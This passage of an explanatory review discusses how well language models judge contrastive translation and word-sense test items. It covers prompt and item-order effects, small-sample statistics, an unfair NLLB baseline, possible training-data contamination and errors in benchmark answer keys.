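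In one pronoun item, the first sentence says the speaker hasn't been to the river for a while, and the second is *It feels great to finally see it*. If the first sentence translates "river" as the feminine *rivière*, the right pronoun is *la*. In a paired item, the translation is the masculine *fleuve*, and the right pronoun is *le*. Each French version of the second sentence is correct in one item and wrong in another, so a model that ignores the first sentence gets half the items right.

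The word-choice items work the same way. *Attack* can be translated as *attaque* or *assaut*, and the correct version repeats whichever word the first sentence used. Since both words are good translations, this item tests consistency rather than word-sense disambiguation.

Ataee and colleagues tested four OpenAI models and eight open ones. They developed four prompts on the first half of each set and kept 100 items per set for the final test. Three of the prompts are simple questions about which translation is more correct. The fourth gives the model steps to follow: find the difference between the two versions, the English word that causes it, what that word refers to in the first sentence, and how the French text translates it.

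The table shows the test results for the plainest prompt and the step-by-step one.

| Model | Pronouns, plain | Pronouns, step by step | Word choice, plain | Word choice, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% | 97% | 94% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 88% | 94% | 91% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91% | 84% | 92% | 94% |
| Phi-4 | 90% | 87% | 89% | 92% |

Ataee and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning gives the best results, though only for the strongest models. The results on pronoun choice don't fit this conclusion well. GPT-4 was the best model with the plain prompt and lost 6 points with the step-by-step prompt. On the development half, the step-by-step prompt raised pronoun accuracy for five of the twelve models and lowered it for six.

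The evidence that stronger models gain more from reasoning comes mainly from a separate experiment in which the models wrote their own translations. In that experiment, reasoning raised GPT-4's BLEU score on the pronoun items from 49.1 to 52.9, although it had made GPT-4 worse at choosing between translations.

The prompt explains how to solve this kind of item, so a gain may come from the instructions rather than the reasoning. It also comes with a general instruction to keep answers short. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral and Llama 3.2 rarely wrote more than ten tokens even when told to reason, so their results provide little evidence about whether reasoning would help them.

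### How much the order matters

To measure the effect of order, Ataee and colleagues compute the accuracy separately for each position of the correct translation and define

$$\text{Inconsistency} = \frac{|\text{Acc}_{\text{correct first}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{correct second}}|}{\text{Acc}_{\text{correct first}} + \text{Acc}_{\text{correct second}}}.$$

It is 0 if the position doesn't affect accuracy and 1 if the model always gives the same number. Mistral scored 1.00 on the development items with one of the plain prompts, so its accuracy was 50%.

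By the same formula, GPT-4o's accuracy of 90% and inconsistency of 0.07 with the plain prompt correspond to accuracies of about 96% in one order and 84% in the other. With the step-by-step prompt, the accuracies are about 98% and 96%, so most of the improvement came from the order in which GPT-4o had done worse.

A low inconsistency doesn't mean that a model gives the same answers in both orders, because the formula compares totals, not single items. GPT-4's 88% with the step-by-step prompt has an inconsistency of 0.00, so it got 88 items right in each order. If these were the same 88 items, the order had no effect. But if the 12 items it got wrong in one order were all different from the 12 it got wrong in the other, only 76 answers stayed the same. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026), which tests language models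 as judges of human and machine-translated text, uses a stricter rule, keeping only the judgements that stay the same when the two texts are swapped.

### A hundred items

GPT-4o's rise from 90% to 97% is a net gain of seven items. If the ten items it missed with the plain prompt were all different from the three it missed with the other prompt, the gain would be 1.94 standard deviations, just short of the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Any overlap would put the gain above the threshold. GPT-4's loss of six items on the test half could easily be chance, but it also lost ten on the development half. Over both halves, the loss is at least 2.2 standard deviations.

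The true uncertainty is larger, because DiscEvalMT's pronoun items come in sets of four with nearly the same sentences.

The two halves also differ in difficulty. With the plain prompt, the four models in the table scored 5 to 12 points higher on the test half of the pronoun items than on the development half, so using a different hundred sentences can change a score as much as using a different model.

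### Why NLLB's 64% is a different measurement

For comparison, Ataee and colleagues included a small version of NLLB-200, which scored 64% on pronouns and 54% on word choice. NLLB can't answer questions, so they had it translate the second sentence, with the French first sentence already in place. They compared its translation with the two options using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are by comparing the vectors of their words, and counted the closer option as NLLB's answer.

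The two options often differ by a single short word, such as *la* or *le*. If NLLB words the rest of the sentence differently, the similarity may depend on any of that wording. A translation with the right pronoun could end up closer to the wrong option, and a translation without any pronoun still counts as an answer. The chat models were given both options and only had to pick one. The 64% therefore mixes NLLB's errors with BERTScore's, and the 33-point gap to GPT-4o doesn't measure how much better GPT-4o handles pronouns.

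NLLB provides probabilities, so it could have been scored in the usual way. Other researchers have scored translation systems this way, and the systems reached up to 82% on pronouns and 57% on word choice. Even these figures are not fully comparable with a prompted choice, but they are a fairer baseline than 64% and 54%.

### Test items in the training data

DiscEvalMT had been public for seven years when Ataee and colleagues tested their models, so its files may be in the training data. The design offers some protection, because memorising a French sentence isn't enough to identify whether it is right in a particular item. A model would also have to memorise which context the sentence goes with.

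In ContraPro, ContraWSD and LingEval97, only the contrastive translations are new. A model that has seen the reference translation could therefore recognise it without using the source sentence, whether the tester compares the model's scores or asks it to choose.

Ataee and colleagues had no newly written items as a control. Hu and Levy did for their word-prediction task, using 222 items from news articles published in one week of March 2023, after the models' training data ended. Another safeguard is a canary, a unique string that test makers put in their files. A model that can reproduce the string has probably seen the files, though a canary can't prevent this contamination.

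### Newer models are judges more often than test subjects

All twelve models in Ataee and colleagues' study have been superseded, and nobody appears to have published a comparable test of late-2026 models. GPT-4o was 97% accurate, so the pronoun items would probably be too easy for the newer models, but this is a guess.

Developers already rely on chat models' ability to judge translations. In Wu and colleagues' WMT entry, comparing candidates in pairs worked clearly better than rating each one separately, at least on the previous year's test set. *North Small Translate* (2026) describes a translation model whose developers had GPT-5.6 Sol rate adequacy and fluency without a reference translation, because older automatic metrics no longer match human ratings well.

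Both uses concern overall quality, so they don't show how often such a judge detects a single wrong pronoun or noun. This matters more now that WMT explicitly allows participants to create and evaluate test suites with language models.

### When the answer key is the problem

The closest evidence on newer models comes from English word senses. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) also used a prompted choice, giving 57 models a sentence with a marked word and a numbered list of the word's WordNet senses. Order mattered little for strong models. Shuffling the list, which normally starts with the most common sense, lowered the scores of five leading models by 0.23 points on average.

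The answer key mattered far more. An earlier project had already corrected the standard test set, but Philippov and colleagues used a panel of models to find 363 items, about 7% of the total, where the models' answers conflicted with the key. Three lexicographers reviewed these items independently, and a sense counted as correct if at least two of them chose it. They changed 211 labels and removed 56 items.

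The table shows how the same answers fare with each version of the key. SANDWiCH is a program trained specifically for word-sense disambiguation.

| System | Original key | First correction | Second correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| SANDWiCH | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |

SANDWiCH beats both language models with the original key but is 10 points behind with the corrected one. The second correction could favour GPT-5.5, because versions of that model were used to choose which items to review. But Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released after those items were chosen, gained 3.3 points from the correction, almost as much as the 3.8 that GPT-5.5 gained.

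Even the three lexicographers agreed only moderately on the disputed items (kappa = 0.54). When Philippov and colleagues merged senses that are hard to tell apart, the best models reached 98.7%.

The sense keys of translation suites have the same problem. Systems already match human accuracy on ContraWSD, so the remaining differences between them may come from faulty items. MuCoW's key is unchecked and probably has more faulty items.

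The same repair should work for these suites. Several models score the items, and people check those where the models agree on an answer that differs from the key. This would miss errors that the models share with the key, so people also need to check a random sample of the other items.

### Choosing a sense and comparing two uses

Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026), in *WiC is Not WSD*, compared ordinary word-sense disambiguation with the Word-in-Context task (WiC), in which a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Six open models with step-by-step prompts averaged 92.7% when they read one sentence and chose the word's sense from a list. In WiC, they averaged 84.9% with the same list and 78.5% without it.

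WiC gives a model two chances to go wrong, because each item has two sentences. A model that picks the right sense 92.7% of the time would get both sentences right in about 86% of pairs, which is close to the 84.9% scored on WiC. Zhou and colleagues conclude that comparing two uses is harder than choosing a sense, but the extra difficulty shows up mainly in the weakest model, the smaller Mistral, which scored 89.2% on single sentences and only 61.5% on WiC. It reached 82.3% when it chose a sense for each sentence and the researchers compared the two choices.

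Without a list, the models also have to decide how finely to divide a word's meanings. They tended to divide them too finely, answering "different" for about two thirds of the pairs although half had the same meaning. Human annotators reread 140 supposed errors on the finest sense distinctions and agreed with the model on 76.

A contrastive item resembles WiC with a list of senses, because its wrong translations show which distinction counts. Producing the answer key requires sorting a word's translations into senses, which is more like WiC without a list. A language model used for this step might split a single meaning in two, as MuCoW's software did. A list of English senses would help only partly because, as Zhou and colleagues caution, sense boundaries may differ between languages.
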